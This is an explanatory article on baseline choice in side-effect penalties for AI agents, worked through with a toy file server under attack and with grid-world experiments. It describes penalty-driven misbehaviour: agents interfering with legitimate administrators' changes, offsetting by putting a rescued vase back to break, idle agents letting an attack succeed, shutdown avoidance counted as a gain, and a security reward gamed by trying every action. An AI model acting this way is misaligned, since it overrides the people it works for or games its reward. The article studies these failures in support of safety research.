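# Baseline choice in side-effect penalties when an adversary is changing the world

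## What a side-effect penalty measures

A side-effect penalty is an amount subtracted from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how far the agent changes the world relative to a reference state, called the baseline. The penalty is also known as an impact measure or impact regulariser. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Designers write the reward for a particular task and leave things out, because nobody who builds a robot to carry boxes can assign a value to every object it might knock over. The penalty is meant to cover all these omissions by getting the agent to disturb whatever the reward leaves out as little as the task allows.

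"Disturb" only has a meaning relative to how the world would otherwise be. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call this the "default world" and observe that the obvious ways of defining it all have shortcomings. The choice is easy when only the agent changes the world, since the world would otherwise have stayed as the agent found it, but it gets harder when something else is changing the world too.

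In a standard example from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), an agent has to eliminate a computer virus without deleting files unnecessarily. But the virus may also be deleting files while the agent works. The penalty could compare the disk with its state when the agent started, or with the state the virus would have left it in. A rescued file counts as no change under the first baseline, but under the second it is a departure from the default, and the agent may be penalized for it. The common baselines came out of an effort to make agents leave other actors alone, and an attacker is another actor. So it is an open question, for each baseline, whether a defending agent is penalized for countering an attack or for failing to counter it.

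A defender does need some restraint. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that urgently patching flaws that AI had helped find in the web language PHP caused some limited outages and delays.

### The reward and the amount taken off it

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a simple model of an agent acting in steps. At each time step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$, which describes everything that matters in the model. The agent picks an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with fixed probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule for picking actions. One available action is the no-op, which is doing nothing for one time step. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as the agent being switched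 off for that step.

The agent is the only decision-maker in this model. The probabilities of moving from one state to the next include the effects of everything else, such as a person eating lunch, a conveyor belt or an intruder on the network. The formulas that follow therefore contain no symbol for an attacker. In this model, an intruder wiping a file is the same kind of event as milk going sour, because both happen unless the agent prevents them.

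With a penalty in place, the agent's total reward at each step becomes

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the actual state after the action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state. The deviation measure $d$ gives how far the actual state is from the baseline, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of deviation. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, use the same form with different letters and find that it covers most proposals in the literature. The baseline, deviation measure and weight are separate choices. A designer can change one and keep the others, which makes it possible to identify which is responsible when an agent behaves badly.

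The baseline in a side-effect penalty is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard the agent should meet. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes this use from other work, which uses similar "do nothing" scenarios as a reference value for judging performance. An agent that exactly matches the baseline state receives no penalty, even if that state is terrible.

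Two examples from Krakovna and colleagues show what the weight has to do. In the first, an agent must get from A to B quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the second, an agent must make an omelette. Both agents would do something irreversible by default. Breaking the vase is a side effect because, as Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP, the agent could have walked around it, but making the omelette requires breaking eggs. A flat prohibition on irreversible actions would save the vase but also rule out the omelette. A penalty is more flexible because a large enough reward can outweigh it.

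Suppose reaching B is worth 10, the detour around the vase reduces the reward by 1, and the omelette is worth 10. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each produce a deviation of 0.1, penalized once. With a weight of $\beta = 30$, the penalty for either breakage is 3. The walking agent gets $10 - 3 = 7$ if it breaks the vase and $10 - 1 = 9$ if it takes the detour, so it goes around. The cook gets $10 - 3 = 7$ for making the omelette and nothing for standing still, so it breaks the eggs. If $\beta$ is below 10, the penalty is smaller than the loss from the detour, and the walking agent breaks the vase. If $\beta$ is above 100, the cook does better by standing still. The deviation measure assigns the same value to both breakages, regardless of which one people mind. The agents treat the vase and the eggs differently only because of the task reward and the weight, and this works here because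 the omelette can't be made without breaking eggs.

The range between too small and too large a weight is wide in this example because of the numbers chosen. A common way to tune the weight is to start very high, where the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does the task. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be narrow, and that tuning with a fixed step size may skip it, taking the agent straight from doing nothing to acting unsafely. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best one for each case, judged by a performance score that recorded the designer's true preferences and that the agent never saw. Practitioners, including anyone setting the weight for a defender before an attack, have no such score.

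The rest of the difficulty is in $s'$. Three baselines recur in the literature:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent was switched on.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be had the agent done nothing since then.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would now be had the agent done nothing in place of its last action only.

The last two baselines are counterfactual, so using them requires working out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This is easy in a small simulated world. Krakovna conceded on AXRP that "doing nothing" is not so well defined in the real world.

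### Relative reachability

A deviation measure could compare two states feature by feature, but then someone has to choose the features. The two best-known measures instead compare what the agent could still do from each state. By these measures, a broken vase matters because the agent can no longer reach the many arrangements of the room that include an intact vase.

The building block is reachability. For two states $x$ and $y$,

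$$\mathrm{Reach}(x; y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. If $\gamma$ is a little under 1, a state that takes longer to reach counts as less reachable. A vase that the agent could break and then glue together again would still cost something, because the intact arrangements have moved further off. If $\gamma$ is exactly 1, only the possibility of getting there matters, and the number of steps drops out. In a world without chance, undiscounted reachability is 1 if the agent can get from $x$ to $y$ at all and 0 if it cannot. Every state reaches itself, so $\mathrm{Reach}(x;x) = 1$.

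The simplest measure built from this is unreachability, $1 - \mathrm{Reach}(s; s')$, which measures whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. Its serious fault is that even a small irreversible act raises undiscounted unreachability to its maximum of 1, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a small grid world where a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, from which it can never retrieve it, or take a slightly longer route and push it sideways. Either push leaves the agent on the far side of the box with the original position out of reach. The penalty is therefore the same for both, so the agent takes the shorter route and pushes the box into the corner. This happened with every baseline they tried.

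Relative reachability repairs the fault by asking about all states instead of one:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\bigl(\mathrm{Reach}(s'; x) - \mathrm{Reach}(s; x),\ 0\bigr).$$

For each state $x$ in the model, the penalty takes the reachability of $x$ from the baseline state $s'$ and subtracts its reachability from the actual state $s$. A positive difference means the agent has lost some ability to reach $x$; if the difference is negative, the agent has gained some, and the $\max$ replaces it with zero. The penalty then sums the results and divides by the number of states, $|\mathcal{S}|$. In the box world, this correctly led the agent to take the longer route, because pushing the box into a corner rules out every arrangement with the box anywhere else, while pushing it sideways rules out far fewer.

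### Attainable utility, and what to do with gains

States are a crude currency, since people care about some of them and are indifferent to most. Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, counts goals instead. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set $\mathcal{G}$ of auxiliary reward functions alongside its real task. The agent never has to pursue them. It only has to keep track of how well it could. Let $Q_g(s,a)$ be the most reward from goal $g$ that the agent could expect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then devoted itself to $g$. With $\varnothing$ for the no-op, the penalty for an action is

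$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \bigl|\,Q_g(s,a) - Q_g(s,\varnothing)\,\bigr|.$$

Turner and colleagues then divide the penalty by a scale, usually the total $\sum_g Q_g(s,\varnothing)$ that the agent could attain after doing nothing, and multiply it by a weight before subtracting it. The division makes the penalty roughly a fraction of the agent's present abilities, so the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards doesn't affect the result.

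It also makes the weight easy to interpret in their experiments. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. No auxiliary goal is attainable after that, so the penalty equals the whole scale, and the net reward for finishing is 1 minus the weight. The agent never finished when the weight was above 1. At small weights, it started pushing a crate into a corner again.

Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary goals at random, thirty by default, and found that five were enough to stop the agent from wedging the crate. Their explanation is that the abilities to pursue different goals rise and fall together. Losing the use of a crate makes most goals that involve crates harder to achieve, including goals that nobody wrote down. Using a few random goals is also much more practical than computing relative reachability exactly, which requires a value for every pair of states and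 is infeasible for anything much larger than a grid world.

The published AUP formula has a baseline built in, since it compares each action with the no-op at the same moment. Krakovna and colleagues took the measure apart from the baseline so as to combine it with others. In their version, if $V_g(s)$ is the most reward from goal $g$ that the agent could collect starting from state $s$,

$$d_{AU}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \bigl|\,V_g(s') - V_g(s)\,\bigr|.$$

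Relative reachability and AUP have the same structure. Each takes a list of things the agent might want to do, compares the agent's ability to do them in the baseline and actual states, and averages the differences. Relative reachability uses a list of states to reach, while AUP uses a list of goals. They also treat the differences in ability differently. Relative reachability, as first published, is a decrease-only penalty. AUP is an absolute penalty, with an absolute value in place of the $\max$ in relative reachability, so it penalizes an agent that becomes better able to pursue some goal as much as one that becomes equally less able.

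Turner and colleagues use an absolute penalty, which counts gains in ability as well as losses, though they admit that penalizing gains looks perverse at first. Their main reason is that an agent that avoids being shut down has gained abilities compared with being off, and a decrease-only penalty would ignore that gain. Krakovna and colleagues note that absolute penalties can interfere with desirable changes more than decrease-only ones do. Either treatment of gains can be used with either measure, and Krakovna and colleagues ran relative reachability with absolute differences and attainable utility with decrease-only ones. A full description of a penalty therefore includes its baseline and its treatment of gains, as well as a name such as "relative reachability" or "AUP".

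### A file server under attack

A very small example shows how these definitions affect a defender. Its figures follow from the published formulas and serve only to illustrate them, since nobody has run the example as an experiment.

A server holds one file, which is either intact (I) or wiped (W). An attacker on the server is either live (L) or removed (R), so the four possible states are (I,L), (W,L), (I,R) and (W,R). Removal is permanent, and so is wiping, because there is no backup. A defender is switched on in (I,L). At each step it can do nothing, hold (which blocks the attacker for that step), remove the attacker, or wipe the file itself. A live attacker wipes an intact file in any step in which the defender neither holds nor removes the attacker.

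| State now | Do nothing | Hold | Remove | Wipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (I,L) | (W,L) | (I,L) | (I,R) | (W,L) |
| (W,L) | (W,L) | (W,L) | (W,R) | (W,L) |
| (I,R) | (I,R) | (I,R) | (I,R) | (W,R) |
| (W,R) | (W,R) | (W,R) | (W,R) | (W,R) |

The last action is the side effect from the virus example, in which a defender may destroy files while clearing out an intruder. A penalty that failed to discourage this would be useless.

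From the table one can read off which states the defender could get to, in any number of steps. With undiscounted reachability every entry is 1 or 0:

| From | to (I,L) | to (W,L) | to (I,R) | to (W,R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (I,L) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (W,L) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (I,R) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (W,R) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every state is reachable from the starting state. In (W,L), the file is gone and the defender can only leave things as they are or remove the attacker, so the reachable states are (W,L) and (W,R). In (I,R), the attacker is gone and the defender can leave the file alone or wipe it, so the reachable states are (I,R) and (W,R). From (W,R), only (W,R) is reachable.

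For example, suppose the defender has removed the attacker in time, so the actual state is (I,R), and the baseline state is (W,L), the world in which the attacker got through. For each of the four states, relative reachability subtracts the entry in the actual state's row from the entry in the baseline's row.

| State in the sum | From baseline (W,L) | From actual (I,R) | Difference | Decrease-only | Absolute |
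|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (I,L) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (W,L) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (I,R) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| (W,R) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum divided by 4 | | | | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Neither world can return to an intact file with a live attacker, so the first line contributes nothing. The second line is a loss because the baseline world has a wiped file and a live attacker, and the defender can no longer reach that state after removing the attacker. The third line, an intact file on a clean server, is a gain, which only the absolute version counts. Both worlds can still reach (W,R), so it adds nothing to either version. The decrease-only deviation is therefore 1/4 and the absolute deviation is 1/2. With a weight of $\beta = 8$, the defender would lose 2 units of reward under the decrease-only version and 4 under the absolute version.

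The same table works for attainable utility if the auxiliary goals are chosen to match. If there are four goals, each giving an undiscounted reward of 1 only the first time the server is in a particular state, then the value of each goal equals the reachability of its state. The AUP measure, which uses absolute differences, is then 1/2. Other auxiliary goals would give different results.

Half of that 1/2 comes from the third line, so part of the absolute penalty is for the outcome that the defender's operators wanted. The decrease-only penalty ignores this success and applies instead to the lost option of having a wiped file and a live attacker, which nobody would miss. The formula gives that option the same quarter share as any other state because it counts options regardless of whether they are worth having.

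A two-vase example from Krakovna and colleagues shows how complete this indifference is. An agent can break either vase, and breakage is permanent. If one vase is broken, the relative reachability penalty is 1/4 when measured against a world where only the other is broken, and 1/2 when measured against a world where both are intact. The room with the vases has exactly the same pattern of reachable states as the server, so relabeling the first vase "attacker" and the second "file" would not change the arithmetic. Removing the attacker would then correspond to breaking the first vase. Unlike on the server, nothing in the room breaks unless the agent breaks it.

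Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight in the sum, perhaps learned from human feedback. If (W,L) had a weight of zero, the decrease-only penalty in the example would vanish. But the penalty would then depend on knowing what people value, and it was supposed to work without that knowledge. On AXRP, Krakovna agreed with the researcher Rohin Shah that an impact measure probably cannot be both useful and neutral about values. Lindner and colleagues make the same objection using a chemical plant whose penalty counts the mass of its waste. An agent could lower the penalty by choosing the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is mostly toxic and another reaction gives off only harmless gas. Changing the weight on the penalty as a whole would not correct this.

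The result also depends on what the defender is able to do, even if it never does it. If the defender could not wipe the file, (I,R) could no longer reach (W,R). The last line of the table would then show a loss too, and the decrease-only penalty for the same rescue would double to 1/2.

The 1/4 is the penalty for one pair of states in one order. In another pair, swapping the actual state and the baseline changes the decrease-only penalty from 0 to 1/2. It is 0 when the actual state is (I,L) and the baseline is (W,L), because the defender has lost nothing, and 1/2 when the two are swapped. The starting state scores 0 against any baseline on the decrease-only measure, because every option is still open there. The rescued server also scores 0 against a baseline of (I,R), because the two states are identical.

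## Comparing the world with how it started

The starting-state baseline is fixed at the initial state, so $s'_t = s_0$ at every time step in the penalty formula. It requires the least computation of the three common baselines because it involves no counterfactual.

The idea is older than side-effect penalties. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) wanted software agents to tidy up after themselves, for instance by re-compressing files they had uncompressed during a job. Under their "restore" constraint, a listed condition that held when the user gave the command must hold again when the agent finishes, unless the command rules that out. Weld and Etzioni assumed that only the agent changes the world, so the agent must have caused any difference between the first state and the last.

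Robotics researchers adopted the same reference point because a machine that learns by trial and error can break itself. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) requires that whenever the experimenter recalls an exploring robot, it can return to its starting state $s_0$ with at least a chosen probability $\delta$. For a learning helicopter, this means being able to land. When the environment's dynamics are known, the requirement is $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Reach}(s_T; s_0)] \ge \delta$, where $s_T$ is the state at recall and $\mathrm{Reach}$ is undiscounted reachability.

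Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained one policy to do a task and another to undo it. If the estimated chance of returning to the starting state after a proposed action is below a threshold, the second policy blocks the action and takes over. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced forced resets by 78% without increasing the steps needed to solve the task.

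These methods suit a robot working alone, because they penalize the agent even for changes it didn't cause. Turner and colleagues note that this baseline can penalize the agent when the hands of a clock move.

### The sushi experiment

Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world to test how an agent responds to changes it did not cause. A conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish toward a hungry diner, moving one square after each of the agent's actions. If the dish reaches the end of the belt, the diner eats it. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode, and no penalty for moving. It can take the dish off the belt by stepping into the dish's square. The route that does this is as long as the route that leaves the dish alone, so the task reward favors neither.

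Krakovna and colleagues scaled performance so that 1 meant reaching the goal without touching the sushi and 0 meant taking it off the belt. They averaged the results over 20 training runs with different random seeds. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it left the sushi alone most of the time. With the starting-state baseline, agents with either the relative reachability or the attainable utility penalty scored 0. These results used the best of eight weights for each penalty, so no weight they tried prevented the interference. Neither discounting nor the choice between decrease-only and absolute penalties made much difference.

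The agent takes the dish off the belt because it would otherwise lose options. Once the diner has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any arrangement of the room with a dish in it. If the dish is off the belt, the agent can still reach many of those arrangements.

Plain unreachability, which measures only whether the agent can get back to the starting state, did not lead to interference. The belt moves after the first action and the agent cannot move it back, so the starting state becomes unreachable whatever the agent does. The penalty then stays at its maximum of 1, and saving the dish would not lower it. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of these experiments, compares this constant penalty to a penalty for moving and says the measure avoids interference "arguably, for the wrong reason".

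*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) used a later version of the experiment, in which interfering required the agent to take a longer route to the sushi. One agent received a bonus for being able to reach randomly chosen future goals, with no baseline to correct for changes it had not caused. It took the longer route and interfered in every episode.

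This bonus is closely related to the starting-state penalty. In a world without chance, anything the agent can reach now was also reachable from the start. Undiscounted relative reachability therefore counts the options lost since then, and penalizing lost options creates the same incentive as rewarding the remaining ones. So the penalty can never fall during an episode. The agent can only stop it from rising, by preventing irreversible changes before they happen.

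Turner and colleagues saw the same behavior with AUP in a world where a pallet slides toward a person. Of the AUP variants they compared, only the one with the starting-state baseline stepped in to stop the pallet.

### A thief in place of the diner

Suppose a thief, rather than a diner, is waiting at the end of the belt. The belt moves as before, and the dish still disappears at the end. A penalty that takes no account of what people value cannot distinguish the two cases, so every number in the agent's calculation is the same and the agent again takes the dish off the belt. Only the researchers' score would change. Saving the dish would now earn a 1, and the agent with no penalty would drop from 0.8 to about 0.2.

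The formal definition of interference doesn't distinguish them either. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues first set the task reward to zero, leaving only the reward or penalty for side effects. An interference incentive exists if some other policy then does better than the default policy, such as doing nothing. Their smallest example has two states. The agent starts in $x_0$ and slips permanently into $x_1$ unless it acts to stay. If the agent receives a bonus for being able to complete future tasks, it has an interference incentive whenever

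$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1),$$

where $F(0)$ and $F(1)$ are the probabilities that a future task will require $x_0$ or $x_1$. From $x_0$ the agent can still get to $x_1$ one step later, so staying costs only a short delay on tasks that require $x_1$. Leaving makes tasks that require $x_0$ impossible. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent tries to stay unless tasks requiring $x_1$ are at least a hundred times as likely.

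If $x_0$ is an intact file and $x_1$ is a wiped one, this interference incentive is a reason to defend the file. It holds under almost any assumption about future tasks, so nobody has to tell the defender that the file is important.

### What the defender pays on the server

On the file server, the snapshot is (I,L), where the file is intact and the attacker is live. The penalty for each of the defender's possible first actions follows from the reachability table.

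| First action | Resulting state | States no longer reachable | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | (W,L) | (I,L), (I,R) | 0.5 |
| Hold | (I,L) | none | 0 |
| Remove the attacker | (I,R) | (I,L), (W,L) | 0.5 |
| Wipe the file | (W,L) | (I,L), (I,R) | 0.5 |

Decrease-only and absolute penalties give the same figures because every state is already reachable from (I,L), so reachability cannot increase. An attainable utility penalty with one goal per state also gives these figures.

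The defender gets the same penalty for letting the attacker wipe the file as for wiping it itself. This penalty gives the defender a reason to act, but some security rewards don't. *OpenSec (2026)*, a training environment for agents that respond to security incidents, does not penalize an agent for letting the attacker advance. It also caps the penalty for mistaken interventions, so a model that tries every available action can earn a high reward while failing at the job.

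The starting-state penalty is the same for removing the attacker as for doing nothing, because losing the two states with a live attacker counts as much as losing the two with an intact file. The penalty applies again at every step while the deviation lasts. With a weight of $\beta = 8$, the total penalty over ten steps is 40 if the defender removes the attacker at once or does nothing, and 0 if it holds throughout.

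So holding the attacker off forever has a lower expected penalty than removing it, even if holding is unreliable. Suppose each hold works 99% of the time. The file then has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps, while removing the attacker would save it for certain. Holding still has the lower expected penalty, because the penalty of 0.5 per step starts only after a hold fails, while with removal it starts at the beginning. If a hold does fail, removing the attacker afterward raises the penalty from 0.5 to 0.75, because the defender has then lost both the file and the option of having a live attacker.

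Plain unreachability would also favor holding here, with a penalty of 0 for holding and 1 for every other action. But this is only because nothing else in the toy server changes. Suppose the server also keeps a log that starts empty and is never empty after the first step. The starting state is then lost whatever the defender does, as in the sushi restaurant, so unreachability is 1 for every action. Relative reachability still favors holding. With eight states in the model, the penalty is 1/8 for holding and 3/8 for doing nothing or removing the attacker. The 1/8 is for the log, which the defender could not have kept empty.

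### When the change is legitimate

Most changes on a real server are not attacks. If the live actor is an administrator deleting an old file on schedule, the penalties in the table stay the same. The defender receives a penalty of 0.5 for allowing the deletion, 0 for blocking it, and 0.5 for permanently locking out the administrator. An agent's incentive to stop others because their changes count against it is called clinginess.

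Weld and Etzioni foresaw much of this trouble when they considered extending their constraints to everyone's actions. An agent that doesn't know other people's goals may undo changes they want. It may start tidying while someone is still working, because it can't tell when the person has finished. It might also spend all its time looking for dangerous activity to prevent and never do its own work. Weld and Etzioni left the extension as an open problem. A starting-state penalty makes the same extension automatically, because it counts everyone's changes.

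This is why researchers usually reject the baseline. Naiff and Goel define it and then drop it, calling the result "stagnation". *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism (2025)* also rejects it because it might penalize changes the agent did not cause.

Undiscounted measures ignore any change the agent could undo, so they give a defender no reason to stop an employee from editing a document if the defender can restore the old version. They treat reversible attacks the same way. If the defender can restore the file from a backup at any time, every state is still reachable after a wipe, and the penalty for doing nothing is 0. The defender then has no reason under the penalty to stop the wipe or to use the backup. The penalty for removing the attacker is still 0.5, because the defender can't bring the attacker back.

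### When the snapshot is years old

Legitimate changes also accumulate, while the snapshot stays the same. For relative reachability, this makes the penalty less sensitive to new attacks. Imagine a server with many files and no backups, where the defender could wipe any file. Leave the attacker out of the model for simplicity. Each missing file halves the number of states the defender can still reach, so with $m$ files gone the penalty is

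$$1 - 2^{-m}.$$

The first missing file adds 1/2 to the penalty, the second adds 1/4, and the tenth adds 1/1024. If staff have deleted nine files over the years, letting an attacker wipe a tenth reduces reward by less than 0.01 per step at a penalty weight of 8. The penalty rises most for the first deletion, which was probably legitimate, and barely rises for the attack.

The penalty could push a defender that can restore old files to reverse years of other people's work. Naiff and Goel warn that agents can do severe harm by undoing their own old effects, because people may have made decisions based on those effects. Undoing changes that other people made carries the same risk.

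Operators could take a new snapshot from time to time, so that accepted changes stop counting toward the penalty. But the new snapshot would also include any unnoticed changes an intruder had made.

### When the attacker is already inside

According to Turner and colleagues, a starting-state baseline assumes that the world already suited the designers' real goals when the agent started. Lindner and colleagues find that impact penalties generally rely on a similar assumption, that people have already arranged the environment to suit themselves. If an attacker acted before the agent started, the attacker has done some of that arranging.

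On the server, the penalties depend heavily on when the snapshot was taken, so the table below compares three possibilities. The figures for a snapshot from before the break-in use (I,R) as the clean state and assume that the defender's model did not predict the break-in. Where two figures appear, the first is the decrease-only penalty and the second the absolute penalty.

| Snapshot | State when the defender acts | Do nothing | Hold | Remove |
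|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break-in | (I,L) | 0.25 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.5 | 0 |
| After the break-in, file intact | (I,L) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After the wipe | (W,L) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

If the snapshot is clean, removing the attacker carries no penalty, and under the absolute penalty it is the only action that carries none. If the attacker is already in the snapshot, removal carries a penalty of 0.5. If the attacker has also wiped the file by then, doing nothing carries no penalty, and removal is the only one of the three actions that does. The penalty then discourages removing the attacker and ignores the wiped file, because both the attacker and the damage are part of the baseline.

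Weld and Etzioni built a similar exemption into a companion rule that forbids the agent from making a listed condition false. If the rule says that a person's files should be unreadable to others, but one is already readable at the start, the agent doesn't have to protect it. The exemption has the advantage that no set of such rules can contradict itself, but it also means that a defender doesn't have to close a security hole that existed before the start.

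Attackers are often inside a network for some time before anyone notices. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on the security company's investigations in 2025, puts intruders' median time in a network before detection at 14 days, up from 11. A weekly snapshot would therefore have included many of these intruders. In a joint advisory published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024), US agencies reported signs that a hacking group called Volt Typhoon had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

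Using an older snapshot would help only if the operators knew how far back to go. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes a backdoor called BRICKSTORM that went undetected for nearly 400 days, while organizations typically keep their logs for 90 days. When the operators found such an intruder, the records of the break-in might no longer exist, and they would then have no obvious way to tell which snapshots were clean.

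## Comparing the world with one where the agent never acted

A snapshot goes out of date because the world keeps changing. The inaction baseline avoids this by running an imagined world alongside the real one. Both start in the same state, but in the imagined world the agent never does anything. If $T_\varnothing$ moves the world forward by one step in which the agent takes the no-op, the baseline after $t$ steps is

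$$s'_t = T_\varnothing^{\,t}(s_0),$$

which means starting from $s_0$ and applying $T_\varnothing$ a total of $t$ times.

### Switched off or standing idle

There are two versions of "never does anything". Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the actual world with one in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To make that a real possibility, they suggest sending the start signal down a wire that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. If $X$ means that the signal gets through, one of their penalties is

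$$R = \max_w \bigl|\,P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\,\bigr|,$$

where $V_w$ is a very long list of measurements describing a possible world $w$, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI has a low impact if switching it on barely changes the probability of any such list.

Krakovna and colleagues use the other version, in which the agent is on but takes the no-op at every step. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two versions differ slightly, because an agent can influence its environment just by being present.

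For a defender, the difference could be large. If the defender had failed to start, staff might have noticed and removed the attacker themselves. The baseline would then be a clean server with its file intact, and removing the attacker would carry no penalty. If the defender were on but idle, staff might assume it was protecting the server, and the attacker would get through. Armstrong and Levinstein recognize part of this problem. They expect people to respond to a failed start by trying again, and suggest preventing the AI from taking those attempts into account. But this would also remove one way for the file to survive in the baseline.

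The calculations below use the no-op version.

### The attack becomes the default

Changes that would have happened anyway appear in both worlds, so they cancel out in the comparison. This solves the problem in the sushi restaurant. With the inaction baseline, the agent performed near-optimally there under every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tested, and the diner got the dish.

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) used the same idea to fix the bonus for future tasks. The agent gets credit for a task only if a reference agent starting from the baseline state could also complete it. In the baseline world, the diner has eaten the sushi, so tasks that require the sushi no longer count, and the agent gains nothing by saving it. The agent that computed this bonus exactly never interfered. In a version that estimated the bonus with a neural network, adding the baseline reduced interference from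 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

They also proved that in a world without chance, no policy can earn more of this bonus than doing nothing. The same is true of penalties that use the inaction baseline. An idle agent matches the baseline exactly, so its penalty is 0, the lowest possible. The penalty therefore never gives a defender a reason to act. If a thief rather than a diner were waiting for the sushi, the agent would let the thief take it.

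Krakovna and colleagues accept that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but they don't count those outcomes as side effects because the agent didn't cause them. This is reasonable for a robot that carries boxes, but a defender's job is to prevent harm that somebody else would cause. According to Turner and colleagues, using the inaction baseline means assuming that the processes already under way when the agent starts suit the designers' real goals. If one of those processes is an attack, the defender's impact is measured against a world where the attack succeeds.

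Armstrong and Levinstein describe a similar case, in which people ask a low-impact AI to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. The AI won't do it, because deflecting the asteroid would have a large impact. Their solution is to have two AIs each compute one of the laser's two coordinates. Each AI limits its impact only in worlds where the other is switched off. In those worlds, the laser misses because it lacks the other coordinate, so giving one correct coordinate has little impact. This stops working if the AIs can observe that they are both active, so it would be hard to use with two defenders on the same network.

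The inaction baseline also requires knowing what the attacker would have done. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't interfere in those cases, but it also shouldn't break the vase in the other 90%. An average over the possibilities can't distinguish these cases, so the baseline has to use the same chance events as the real world. The researchers don't know how to do this outside a simulation. A defender has the same problem with an intruder who might wipe the file, because once it has removed the intruder, nobody can observe what the intruder would have done.

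### What defending costs on the server

On the file server, if the defender does nothing, the attacker wipes the file in the first step. Nothing changes after that, so the baseline stays at (W,L), with the file wiped and the attacker live.

| First action | Resulting state | Decrease-only penalty | Absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | (W,L) | 0 | 0 |
| Hold | (I,L) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Remove the attacker | (I,R) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
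| Wipe the file | (W,L) | 0 | 0 |

Doing nothing carries no penalty because the actual state is the same as the baseline. From (W,L) the defender can reach only the two states with a wiped file. If the defender holds, it can still reach all four states, including the two with an intact file. The absolute penalty counts those two as deviations and comes to 2/4, all of it for saving the file. The decrease-only penalty ignores these gains and is 0.

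Removing the attacker gives the same pair of states as in the first worked example, so the decrease-only penalty is again 0.25 and the absolute penalty 0.5. Half of the absolute penalty is for saving the file, while all of the decrease-only penalty is for removing the attacker permanently. If the defender could let the attacker back in, the decrease-only penalty would fall to 0, but the absolute penalty would still be 0.5.

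The last line of the table is the most worrying. The defender received a penalty of 0.5 for wiping the file itself under the starting-state baseline, but it receives none here, because the attacker would have wiped the file anyway. The article *low impact* describes a similar problem in which two AIs have the same task and each would continue it if the other stopped. Each AI can calculate that its own actions make almost no difference, even though together they have a very large impact. On the server, the penalty no longer discourages the side effect it was supposed to prevent, and this failure becomes more serious as the default outcome gets worse.

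### The vase that goes back on the belt

The inaction baseline can also give an agent a reason to undo its own work and return the world to the baseline, which is called offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues tested this by replacing the sushi on the conveyor belt with a vase, which breaks if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. An episode lasts 20 steps, and moving carries no penalty. The agent should take the vase off and leave it off. But the vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so an agent that has saved it may keep receiving a penalty for the difference. It can avoid this by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break.

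An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1 and so almost always left the vase safe. With the inaction baseline, the results depended on the deviation measure:

| Measure | Discounted | Undiscounted |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Offsets | Leaves the vase safe |
| Relative reachability, decrease-only | Offsets | Leaves the vase safe |
| Relative reachability, absolute | Offsets | Offsets |
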